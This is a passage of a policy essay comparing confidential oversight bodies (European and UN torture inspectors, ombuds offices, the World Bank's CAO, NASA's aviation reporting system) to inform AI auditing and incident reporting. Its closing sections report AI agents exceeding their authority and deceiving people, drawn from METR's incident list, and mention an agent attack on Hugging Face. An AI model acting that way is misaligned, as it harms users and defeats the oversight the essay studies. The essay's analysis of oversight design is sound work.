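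Russia had no comparable incentive. In a public statement in July 2001, the CPT criticised it for failing to investigate properly the ill-treatment of detainees at Chernokozovo, in Chechnya. A second statement, in 2003, singled out ORB-2, a police unit in Grozny, for the frequency and gravity of the allegations against it. A third, in 2007, raised concerns about ORB-2 again. The abuse had still not ended by 2019, when the CPT issued a fourth statement raising concerns about torture in Chechnya.

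The CPT's public statements did not end its visits. It made 30 visits to Russia between 1998 and 2021, many of them after it first publicly condemned the government. Azerbaijan admitted delegates about 14 months after the statement of July 2024, and they visited a detention centre run by the state security service in Baku. Inspectors with a legal right to enter therefore have less reason to stay silent for fear of losing access, although that right depends on the state remaining in the treaty.

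The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia remained bound by the anti-torture convention. The CPT issued its fifth statement on Russia in November 2024. Russia gave notice of withdrawal from the convention in October 2025, complaining that the Council had blocked the election of a new Russian member to the CPT. The withdrawal took effect on 1 November 2026. According to the CPT, no independent external body can now monitor detention in Russia.

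When Russia gave notice that it was leaving the convention, the CPT (2025) noted that the government had agreed to publish only four of the committee's reports. The convention has no rule that releases the rest when a state leaves. Russia therefore avoids future inspections and can still block publication of the remaining reports on past ones.

### When UN inspectors cannot get in

The United Nations has a similar body, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture (SPT), for countries that have joined an optional protocol to the UN Convention against Torture. The protocol also gives inspectors a right of entry and keeps their reports confidential unless the state requests publication. If a state refuses to cooperate or to improve matters, the SPT can ask another UN body, the Committee against Torture, to make a public statement or publish the report. This sanction is stronger than the CPT's,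 at least on paper, because the Committee against Torture can release the full findings by a simple majority vote.

The SPT can also publicly suspend a visit, as it did in Azerbaijan in 2014 and in Ukraine in 2016, when officials kept its delegates out of some places of detention. Both visits resumed within seven months. A suspension puts pressure on the government without revealing what detainees have told the delegates, much like an ICRC announcement that dialogue is going badly.

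Suspending a visit to Australia did not secure the cooperation the SPT needed. UTS's *UN torture prevention team halts an Australian visit. Why?* (2022) reports that an SPT delegation arrived on 16 October 2022 for a 12-day visit and suspended it after a week. The states of New South Wales and Queensland had refused entry to places of detention, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Urgent action needed following termination of UN inspection*. The SPT terminated the visit in February 2023. It had previously done this only in Rwanda, and had made more than 80 visits elsewhere, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Australia's credibility on human rights at risk*.

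Rappler reported that the SPT praised its cooperation with Australia's federal authorities. The federal government had accepted the treaty, but the states ran the prisons. Later in 2023, Queensland passed a law to enable SPT visits, so the public dispute may have helped there.

### Carver and Handley's study

Individual cases cannot show how much torture the inspections prevent. Richard Carver and Lisa Handley tried to measure this in *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), a study of 16 countries between 1985 and 2014. The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT), which campaigns for prison monitoring, commissioned and paid for the research. In a summary with the same title as the book, Carver says the researchers agreed to the project only after the APT guaranteed their independence.

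They treated each country in each year as one observation, which gave them 480. They scored torture from 0 to 5 according to its frequency, geographical spread and severity, using interviews as well as published reports. They also scored 66 preventive measures from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully in effect). The measures fell into four groups, and the researchers scored law separately from practice:

- safeguards in detention, such as prompt access to a lawyer and a doctor;
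- investigation and prosecution of torturers;
- monitoring of places of detention;
- bodies that handle complaints.

When the researchers compared each group of measures with torture separately, detention practice had the strongest association with lower torture scores, followed by prosecution and then monitoring. After they controlled for democracy, conflict, economic development and population, only detention practice still had a nearly consistent, statistically significant association with less torture. Complaints bodies had no measurable effect. APT's *Yes, Torture Prevention Works* (2016) reports a moderate association for international visits, including the CPT's. The researchers attributed its moderate strength to the visitors' limited presence in each country.

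The study may understate what monitoring can do. It counted only torture, but much of a monitor's work concerns squalid cells and other ill-treatment. It also combined frequent inspections with rare ones. Between late 2004 and 2006, staff of Georgia's Public Defender visited every police station in the capital every few days, which clearly affected how police treated detainees. Petersen (2018) argues in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* that averaging across countries hid this success. Petersen, a former vice-chair of the SPT, also suggests that better detention practice, the strongest factor in the study, may have resulted partly from monitoring.

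Petersen suggests that some of the apparent progress may reflect police switching to methods that leave no marks, such as sleep deprivation, because they know inspectors are looking for bruises. The torture score could then fall while the suffering continued. Petersen raises this possibility for Turkey in particular, where the researchers saw methods become less severe before torture became less frequent.

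The study offers little evidence about confidentiality itself, but it recorded whether governments let international visitors publish their findings and whether national monitors published theirs. Countries where monitors published reports tended to have less torture, as the pressure hypothesis predicts. But a government that has already decided to stop torture has less to fear from publication, so that decision may have come before the reports.

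The CPT could visit only five of the 16 countries (Georgia, Hungary, Norway, Turkey and the United Kingdom). The researchers did not examine what happened to monitors' recommendations, or whether visitors learned more when they promised secrecy. Someone with access to the CPT's files could better test the effect of secrecy by checking whether officials in the 20 states that now accept automatic publication became less forthcoming after their states accepted it.

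### A right of access for AI auditors

An evaluator with a legal right to enter an AI company could criticise the company without fear of not being invited back, a concern that METR admits has influenced its judgement. Only a legislature can create such a right, but a contract could copy the CPT's other main protection by letting the evaluator speak publicly under stated conditions. For example, the evaluator could be allowed to issue a public warning if the developer withheld agreed access or missed a fixed deadline for repairing a serious fault, provided the developer had first had a chance to respond. The contract could still protect technical secrets, as existing redaction rights do. It should also prevent a developer that ends the arrangement early from keeping the evaluator's existing findings secret, as Russia has kept 23 of the CPT's reports secret.

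## Ombuds offices in workplaces, governments and development banks

Unlike the ICRC and the CPT, which go into closed institutions to look for abuse, ombuds offices mostly wait for people to bring them problems. They therefore depend on the trust of employees and citizens as well as on management's cooperation. The name covers two kinds of institution that treat confidentiality very differently. A classical ombudsman investigates complaints against government and publishes findings, while an organisational ombuds listens to an employer's staff in confidence and conducts no formal investigations.

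### Two institutions with one name

The classical model comes from Sweden, whose 1809 constitution created a parliamentary ombudsman to supervise judges and officials. Classical ombudsmen usually work in private until they reach a conclusion. They can then criticise a department publicly and recommend a remedy, but they cannot order one. In 2026 their worldwide association adopted seven ethical principles, one of which combines transparency with confidentiality, according to Ombudsman Malta's *International Ombudsman Institute adopts Guide to the Ethical Principles of Ombudspersons* (2026).

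Public criticism from an ombudsman does not always get a problem fixed, as Alberta shows. Its parliamentary ombudsman's office, the oldest in North America, received 5,647 cases in its latest reporting year, according to the Alberta Ombudsman's *2024-2025 report reveals record number of complaints*. An earlier investigation had found that a programme for people with developmental disabilities relied too heavily on IQ scores to decide who was eligible. The Ombudsman reported that the government had still not implemented the resulting recommendations, and that people were bringing new complaints about the same problem.

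Organisational ombuds work for companies, universities, hospitals and other employers. An employee can describe a problem, learn what the options are and ask the ombuds to mediate or pass on a message. The ombuds also tells senior managers about patterns, such as repeated complaints about one department, without revealing who complained. The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) sets out four principles for this work:

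- Independence: the ombuds reports to the highest possible level, controls the office's staff and budget, and holds no other job that would compromise the role.
- Impartiality: the ombuds has no stake in the outcome and argues for fair procedures, never for one of the parties.
- Informality: visits are voluntary, and the ombuds makes no business decisions, conducts no formal investigations and takes no part in discipline.
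- Confidentiality: the ombuds does not reveal who came or what they said, and keeps no permanent record of it.

An ombuds may break confidentiality if they decide there is an imminent risk of serious harm. According to Ombuds Blog's *IOA Seeks Feedback on Final Draft of Standards of Practice* (2026), the final draft of the International Ombuds Association's revised standards also allows disclosure when the visitor gives permission, when the ombuds is formally accused of misconduct, and when the law requires it.

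The exception for imminent harm suits a threat of violence better than a danger that develops slowly. Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells an ombuds that the safeguards for a model due out in six months are inadequate. The harm could be enormous, but the ombuds might reasonably decide that it was not imminent. The International Ombuds Association's *An Overview of Ombuds Confidentiality* (2023) suggests that organisations working on national security may need their own interpretation of the exception. The charter of an AI developer's ombuds office could likewise list the dangers that qualify, so that the ombuds would not have to define them during a crisis.

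### Telling the ombuds is not telling the employer

Suppose an employee tells an ombuds that her supervisor is harassing her. Telling the human resources department would normally put the employer "on notice", meaning that the law would treat it as knowing about the problem and might require it to act. A properly structured ombuds office, however, has no authority to receive complaints on the employer's behalf. If the employee later sues, the employer may therefore be able to argue that it never knew. Talking to the ombuds also doesn't pause any deadline for a formal claim.

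This separation gives the employee some control. She can find out what a formal complaint would involve before starting a process she may be unable to stop. She can also let the ombuds report the problem for her, which puts the employer on notice. But she needs to understand the difference between talking to the ombuds and reporting to the employer. Someone who has described harassment to an ombuds paid by the company could easily believe she has reported it. The association therefore tells ombuds offices to explain the rule on their websites, in their promotional material and in all their communications with visitors.

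The rule also protects employers. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026), in its report on a proposed state law, lists as one benefit that organisations could be confident they would not be liable for communications with the ombuds. This may encourage more companies to open ombuds offices. But it also means that an ombuds could hear about a serious danger many times without the company becoming legally obliged to deal with it.

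### Two rulings about one ombuds

US courts have disagreed about whether an ombuds can keep these conversations out of a lawsuit. Two of the leading cases concerned Therese Clemente, an ombuds at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas.

Mary Kientzy, a security officer, sued the company for sex discrimination after it dismissed her in 1988. She wanted to question Clemente, who she argued had received information from members of staff, including a member of the disciplinary committee who had since died. The ruling in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Kientzy v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1991) applied a test with four conditions:

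1. The people involved believed that their communication would stay private.
2. Their relationship could not continue without confidentiality.
3. Society considers the relationship worth fostering.
4. Disclosure would harm the relationship more than it would help the court decide the case correctly.

The judge, David Noce, found that all four conditions were met and recognised a privilege. He noted that the office had received about 4,800 communications since 1985 and had refused to give its files on Kientzy even to the company. Her lawyers could still ask other witnesses what they knew about her dismissal, but not what they had told Clemente. They could not question the committee member who had died.

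Frank Carman, a manager whom the company laid off in 1992, sued for age discrimination and asked for Clemente's notes. The trial judge refused, but the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit reversed that decision in *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1997). The appeal judges agreed that settling disputes without litigation was valuable, but said the company had offered no evidence that ombuds offices did this better than other methods, or that its own office was especially successful. They thought the figure of 4,800 communications showed little without context.

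The judges also doubted that employees would stop talking to an ombuds without a privilege. They thought employees would worry mainly that the ombuds favoured the company and would repeat everything to management. A rule about evidence in lawsuits would not remove that fear. The court accepted that managers would probably be less willing to share damaging information without a privilege, but the company had given no reason to think that they were eager to confess wrongdoing even with one.

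In effect, the company relied on the candour hypothesis, and the court asked for proof. The company supplied none. That does not show the hypothesis is false, but the judges were right to separate two kinds of secrecy. An employee may care a great deal about keeping her name from her manager and much less about keeping it from a court in some future lawsuit.

The association's overview cites several decisions that protected ombuds, including a 2019 ruling about Nebraska's state ombuds office, but an ombuds in a private company still cannot count on the same protection. In February 2026, the American Bar Association voted to urge every state to pass a law preventing anyone from compelling ombuds to disclose confidential information. In March, its ombuds committee was just starting to plan its approach to state legislatures, according to Ombuds Blog's *ABA Ombuds Committee Signals Pivot to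 State Legislative Strategy* (2026). An evaluator who promises confidentiality to an AI company's staff has no privilege like the ICRC's, and should warn them that a court might order disclosure.

### Private mediation and published investigations at the World Bank Group

The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) does both confidential and public work. It handles complaints about projects backed by two parts of the World Bank Group: the International Finance Corporation (IFC), which lends to and invests in private companies, and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), which insures investments. Anyone who believes they have been or may be harmed by a project's environmental or social effects can complain.

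CAO first assesses the complaint and explains two options. In dispute resolution, its mediators help the complainants and the company negotiate in confidence. In a compliance investigation, CAO examines whether IFC or MIGA followed its own rules and publishes the result. If either side refuses mediation, the complaint goes to the compliance staff, who decide whether to investigate.

A 2007 complaint about Wilmar, a palm oil company with IFC backing, went through both mediation and an audit. Community groups and campaigners in Indonesia accused Wilmar's subsidiaries of clearing land without the consent of the people who used it. CAO mediated a settlement on land and compensation between the company and villagers in Sambas, West Kalimantan. CAO's auditors found that commercial pressure had influenced how IFC assessed the risks of its deals with Wilmar. After CAO published the audit, World Bank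 president Robert Zoellick suspended IFC's palm oil investments in September 2009, pending a new strategy for the industry.

Mediation helped particular villagers, but it could not have corrected the way IFC assessed other palm oil companies. The audit dealt with that wider problem, and it had an effect because the president could stop the investments. A confidential settlement alone would have left the public unaware of IFC's mistake.

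Few cases have gone so well. IFC/MIGA (2020), an external review commissioned by the two institutions' boards, found that only 37% of parties chose dispute resolution in the financial years 2013 to 2019. About 75% of those cases ended in full or partial resolution. But both sides had agreed to negotiate in these cases, so mediation might have done worse in the others. Of 30 complaints that went to the compliance staff between 2016 and 2019, the company alone had refused mediation in half, the complainants alone in 30%, and both in 20%.

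Complainants who had been through mediation generally agreed that CAO had not favoured either side, whether or not they reached a settlement. The reviewers could not assess the views of companies that had failed to settle, because too few of them answered the survey.

Compliance investigations had much worse results. IFC or MIGA had satisfactorily remedied the breach and the related harm in only 13% of the projects CAO was monitoring, and had partly done so in another 37%. When IFC disagreed with a finding, it did not correct the problem. Delays in the compliance process added to the difficulty.

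| Stage | Limit in CAO's guidelines (working days) | Average time taken (working days) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the complaint is eligible | 15 | 22 |
| Assessing it and offering mediation | 120 | 156.5 |
| Deciding whether to investigate | 45 | 129 |
| Investigating | None | 361 |
| Management's comments and response, and release of the report | 40 | 137 |

The whole process took 782 working days on average, or about three years. By then, IFC had often stopped doing business with the company, which made it extremely difficult to put anything right. The compliance staff handled 63% of the cases with less than a quarter of CAO's budget. But the reviewers could not explain why the last stage took 97 working days longer than the guidelines allowed, and said that such delays could raise doubts about transparency. IFC's managers could comment on a draft report during this stage, but complainants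 saw only the final version.

The reviewers also criticised CAO's position within the World Bank Group. CAO and the senior managers of IFC and MIGA all reported to the group's president, who rarely settled disputes between them. The review recommended that CAO report to the boards instead, and the boards adopted this arrangement in a policy that took effect in July 2021.

Implementation remained poor. IFC's action plans included 88% of CAO's compliance recommendations, but only 17% of the actions for particular projects had been carried out (CAO, 2025). Some of the plans may have been too recent to complete. The 17% is also not directly comparable with the earlier 13%, which measured whether remedies were satisfactory.

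The new reporting line created a different problem in 2026, when IFC's board rejected CAO's findings that an investment in Cambodian microfinance had broken IFC's safeguard policies. CAO's head then resigned (Dooley, 2026, *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance*). In TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), two campaigners who help communities bring such complaints called the board's decision unprecedented. A board has more authority than an ombuds to make managers act, but it is also responsible for the investments under criticism.

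In June the World Bank (2026) announced that its boards had approved merging CAO with the offices that handle complaints about the bank's lending to governments. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) reports that the new body had no detailed policy yet and that civil society groups doubted its independence. Dabang's *Nigeria’s Ibrahim Pam Named Acting Head Of World Bank Accountability Office* (2026) reports that Pam, the chair of one of the other offices, has taken charge of CAO until the group appoints a permanent head for the merged body. The 2020 reviewers had thought a merger possible, but only after several years of testing the reforms they recommended.

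### Evidence that ombuds offices change organisations

CAO's figures are unusually informative, but they mainly measure what happens to individual complaints. The prospect of a complaint may also make IFC's staff more careful, which could matter more than any single case. The 2020 reviewers believed in this effect but said nobody had tried to estimate it. They did find some policy changes. For example, after an investigation of a port project in Togo, the World Bank Group revised its environmental guidelines for ports to deal better with coastal erosion.

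There is much less evidence about organisational ombuds. Visitor numbers show that people use an office, but not whether managers changed anything. The International Ombuds Association's *Resources for Practicing Ombuds* describes a project on effectiveness that is still collecting examples of how ombuds report to their organisations. The confidentiality rules make better research difficult, because an ombuds who destroys notes cannot show that a warning reached the chief executive before a scandal.

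Researchers could still evaluate an ombuds office without reading anyone's complaint. The ombuds could record the general problems raised with management, the date of each warning and management's response. If several employers opened offices at different times, researchers could compare staff turnover, formal grievances and lawsuits before and after each opening. A rise in formal grievances might be a good sign if the ombuds had helped people make complaints they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

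### Confidential channels for employees of AI companies

Employees of an AI company may notice a danger long before an evaluator does. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to provide a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

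Company reporting lines meet part of this request. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and has a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff a way to report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it, or to the board if the report was about that executive. Unlike a conversation with an ombuds, these reports go directly to the company, so it cannot easily claim ignorance, but it also decides how seriously to take them.

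Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required some AI developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The requirement, which SB 53 added to the state's Labor Code as section 1107.1, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Certain employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses.

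Hotline callers often never find out whether anyone acted, and the monthly updates address this. The quarterly reports make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. However, the law doesn't require anyone independent to receive the report or check the investigation. Anonymity may also be weak in practice, because a description of a particular experiment could identify one of the few people who worked on it.

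The channel is also limited to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an unrelated product who discovers a problem may not be covered. The same section forbids retaliation against covered employees who take such concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not mention outside evaluators, so an employee who speaks to METR during an assessment cannot assume that SB 53 protects the conversation. An evaluator's contract should therefore expressly forbid retaliation.

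It is too early to judge the channel's results. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed, but the law does not require companies to publish even the number of internal reports they receive, though that number would reveal no technical secrets. The channel is separate from the confidential safety filings that SB 53 requires developers to send to the state. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous channel in November 2025 so that employees can report breaches of the AI Act directly to it.

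Some employees need advice before they decide whether to report a concern. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, runs a service called Third Opinion for people inside AI companies. An employee sends an anonymous question that leaves out confidential details, and the service finds independent experts and passes back their answers. This could help someone who has noticed an odd test result but can't tell whether it is dangerous. Psst, another nonprofit, lets technology workers put information in an encrypted digital safe and looks for connections with what others have deposited. An ombuds makes similar connections when several visitors describe the same problem.

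These services avoid an ombuds office's dependence on the employer, but they have no access to the company. Their experts must rely on one person's account, which lacks important details. They also exist to help employees who have concerns, so a developer would have little reason to accept them as neutral. An evaluator working inside the company can more easily check such an account against internal records. Before interviewing staff, the evaluator should tell them whether it will pass on what they say and whether speaking to it counts as reporting a problem to the company.

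## NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential reports from all of US aviation, whereas an ombuds hears about problems in one organisation. ASRS publishes many of the reports without names. For 50 years it has persuaded people to describe their own mistakes, but it cannot make anyone fix the hazards they report.

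### Why the regulator gave the job to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but NASA (2021) notes that no mechanism existed for warning other airlines.

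The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975. Pilots had good reason not to tell the FAA about their errors, because it also fines them and suspends their licences. The FAA recognised that this enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners. The FAA asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports instead. NASA's system opened on 15 April 1976.

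The FAA agreed to fund the system, so NASA is not financially independent of the regulator. Pilots can trust NASA mainly because it has no enforcement powers and does not tell the FAA who filed a report.

### What happens to a report

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes a typical case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. While flying in California, he briefly entered controlled airspace without permission. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to remain clear, so he thought he was cleared to enter. Nothing happened, but another pilot could make the same mistake with an airliner nearby.

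NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff process such a report:

1. **Submission.** The reporter sends a form online or by post. A strip at the top carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. **Screening.** Two analysts, usually experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to the FAA or whoever else could fix it.
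3. **Matching.** Analysts group reports about the same event and choose some for detailed study.
4. **Call-back.** An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify what happened.
5. **Removal of identities.** NASA returns the strip to the reporter as a receipt and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.
6. **Publication.** The finished record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

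NASA keeps no copy of the identification strip, so it has no name to hand over if a court later asks for one. This protects reporters even without the legal privilege that ombuds offices have struggled to obtain. It also means nobody can go back to the reporter with new questions. The FAA's official guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

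NASA does not remove names from reports of crimes or accidents. It sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes.

### The limits of immunity

Reporters get two kinds of legal protection. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if all these conditions hold:

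- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip provides that proof. Most air traffic controllers come under a separate programme with its own terms.

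The FAA and the courts have enforced these limits. In a ruling published by Justia, a federal appeals court upheld the suspension of a pilot named Booher, who had filed a report but did not contest a finding that he had broken a rule deliberately. Even an unintended violation may not qualify for a waiver of sanction. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which the NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, found that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent and refused the waiver.

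### Reports received and hazards fixed

According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts by April 2026, or about one alert for every 280 reports. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. More than half of that month's reports came from airline and air taxi pilots, and only 266 came from controllers.

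Many of the resulting fixes are small. In 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that warned pilots off a closed area. Another alert that year led the FAA to find that two of its charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern, in which aircraft circle while waiting. NASA says ASRS also contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight.

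### Why the counts are not accident rates

Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports depends on people's willingness to report as well as on how dangerous flying is. ASRS received about 108,000 reports in 2019, 66,000 in 2020 and 106,000 in 2023. The fall came when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so it does not show that flying had become safer. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA called the later rise a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture". That may be right, but an increase in hazards could also have produced more reports.

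A change in how people report can also have a large effect on the data. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, controllers' share of reports rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, after a new programme for controllers began sending copies of reports to ASRS. The increase is not evidence that controllers became more careless.

NASA does not verify the reports either, and it says the number of accidents it has prevented is unknowable. To estimate that number, a researcher would need to know what would have happened without the warnings, and no other country or period offers a clean comparison. The case for ASRS therefore depends on individual hazards that someone fixed after an alert.

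### Close calls before the 2025 Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was approaching runway 33. The helicopter was on Route 4, which followed the Potomac River beneath that approach. A helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet over the eastern shore would have passed about 75 feet below a landing plane.

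Pilots had been reporting close calls there for years. A July 2015 report to ASRS described a near miss between a helicopter and a plane heading for runway 33. In April 2024, an airline pilot landing on another runway reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that controllers had not mentioned, and suggested better separation between planes and helicopters along the river.

NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) compared what the various reporting systems contained about encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport.

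| Source | Period | Encounters recorded | Average per year | Who could see the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 | Anyone |
| Airline pilots' reports to their companies' programmes | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 | Airlines and an FAA data-sharing programme |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 | 2.1 | FAA and the data-sharing programme |
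| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 | FAA and the data-sharing programme |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | 0 | 0 | Army |
| Radar: within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 | About 4,700 | FAA and the data-sharing programme |

Most of the radar encounters were probably not emergencies, because pilots who can see each other may legally pass that close. But in 85 of them, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Anyone judging the danger from ASRS alone would have seen less than one report a year.

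The FAA had access to nearly all of this information, and its officials admitted at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed the signs. One of its automated systems flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as near collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period.

After an airliner narrowly avoided a military helicopter near runway 33 in May 2013, the airport's tower staff formed a working group on helicopter safety (FlightGlobal, 2026). Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reports that the FAA did not adopt the group's proposals for Route 4. Price, who led the NTSB's study of the safety data, also found that staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues, a risk that a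 waiver of fines does not remove.

The NTSB named the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review the available data and its failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. The FAA removed that section of the route six weeks after the collision. ASRS had collected credible warnings and made them public, but the FAA did not act on them before the fatal collision.

Confidentiality probably contributed to the failure, though not through ASRS, whose reports anyone could read. The airlines' programmes held far more recent reports, but they shared them only within a closed network. Even the NTSB needs the network's approval to obtain its data and further approval to publish them. Helicopter operators were mostly unaware that they had set off collision alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures once it found out. The NTSB has recommended a public database of close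 encounters and that everyone involved in one be notified promptly.

### Proposals for an AI version

Several proposals since 2025 would apply this model to AI. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, called for a voluntary, federally funded hub modeled partly on ASRS. Contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. ARI argued that without legal guarantees of confidentiality, databases mostly collect incidents that the media have already covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also cited ASRS as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting.

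The most developed plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented for comment in August. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, warn affected organisations and publish guidance. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the coalition behind it has more than 120 members, including Nvidia and Cisco. Joining would be voluntary. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, with an exception for security.

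Accascina supports the idea but points out that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, since its participants would run it and governments could only observe. He also worries that companies might treat embarrassment as a safety reason for withholding a report. He proposes a default under which reports stay confidential, lessons become public, and the company involved can correct errors but cannot decide alone whether publication is safe. ASRS already works much like this, and the closed network around Washington shows what can go wrong without such a default.

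Other proposals would make reporting mandatory. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) favours a legal duty that covers near misses, as nuclear regulation does. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill of July 2026, would require developers to report incidents once their training runs pass a computing threshold, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Near Washington, air traffic controllers' mandatory reports recorded about four times as many close calls a year as their voluntary ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined nine cases from safety-critical industries, also discusses roles for mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels.

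### Pilots and companies have different reasons to report

ASRS protects individuals from their regulator, but AI reports would mostly come from companies, since NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* describes incident reporting as typically going from industry to an authority. This difference weakens the comparison with aviation.

Immunity is harder to justify for a company than for a pilot. Pilots are in the plane when they make a mistake, so they have a strong reason not to repeat it even without the threat of a fine. A developer may save money by accepting a risk that falls mainly on other people, and waiving penalties would increase that saving. A reader of Accascina's article doubted that legislators would offer AI companies such a deal after the security failures of summer 2026. SAFE could not offer it anyway, because an industry body has no power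 to waive a regulator's penalties.

A law could copy the FAA's exclusions and waive fines only for inadvertent near misses that a company reported promptly. OpenAI would then have gained no immunity for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, because the attack did real damage. But it is hard to say what counts as inadvertent for a company. Its managers may have known for months that a safeguard was weak and released the model anyway, without intending the incident that followed.

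Anonymity would also protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. A pilot whose name is removed is one of hundreds of thousands, but so few companies train the most capable models that a description of an unusual incident could easily reveal which one was responsible.

The same reader noted that radar can detect aircraft that nobody reports. An incident inside an AI company may stay unknown unless the company discloses it or it reaches someone else's computers, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

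### The incidents that companies report to METR

METR already keeps a small collection of this kind, which it began for its report on four AI companies in 2026. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs.

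Companies shared only two of the 44 incidents with METR in confidence, and METR lists those two without naming the companies. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, including 21 in reports that Anthropic published about its models. As with ASRS, these counts do not measure how often incidents occur. Anthropic's large share may only mean that it published more detail than its competitors. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report.

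Two reports are too few to show whether confidentiality makes companies more open. Companies may also be reluctant to confide in METR because it publishes critical assessments of them as well as collecting their incident reports. In aviation, NASA collects reports of near misses and a separate agency, the NTSB, investigates accidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that outside experts lead or review investigations into serious incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

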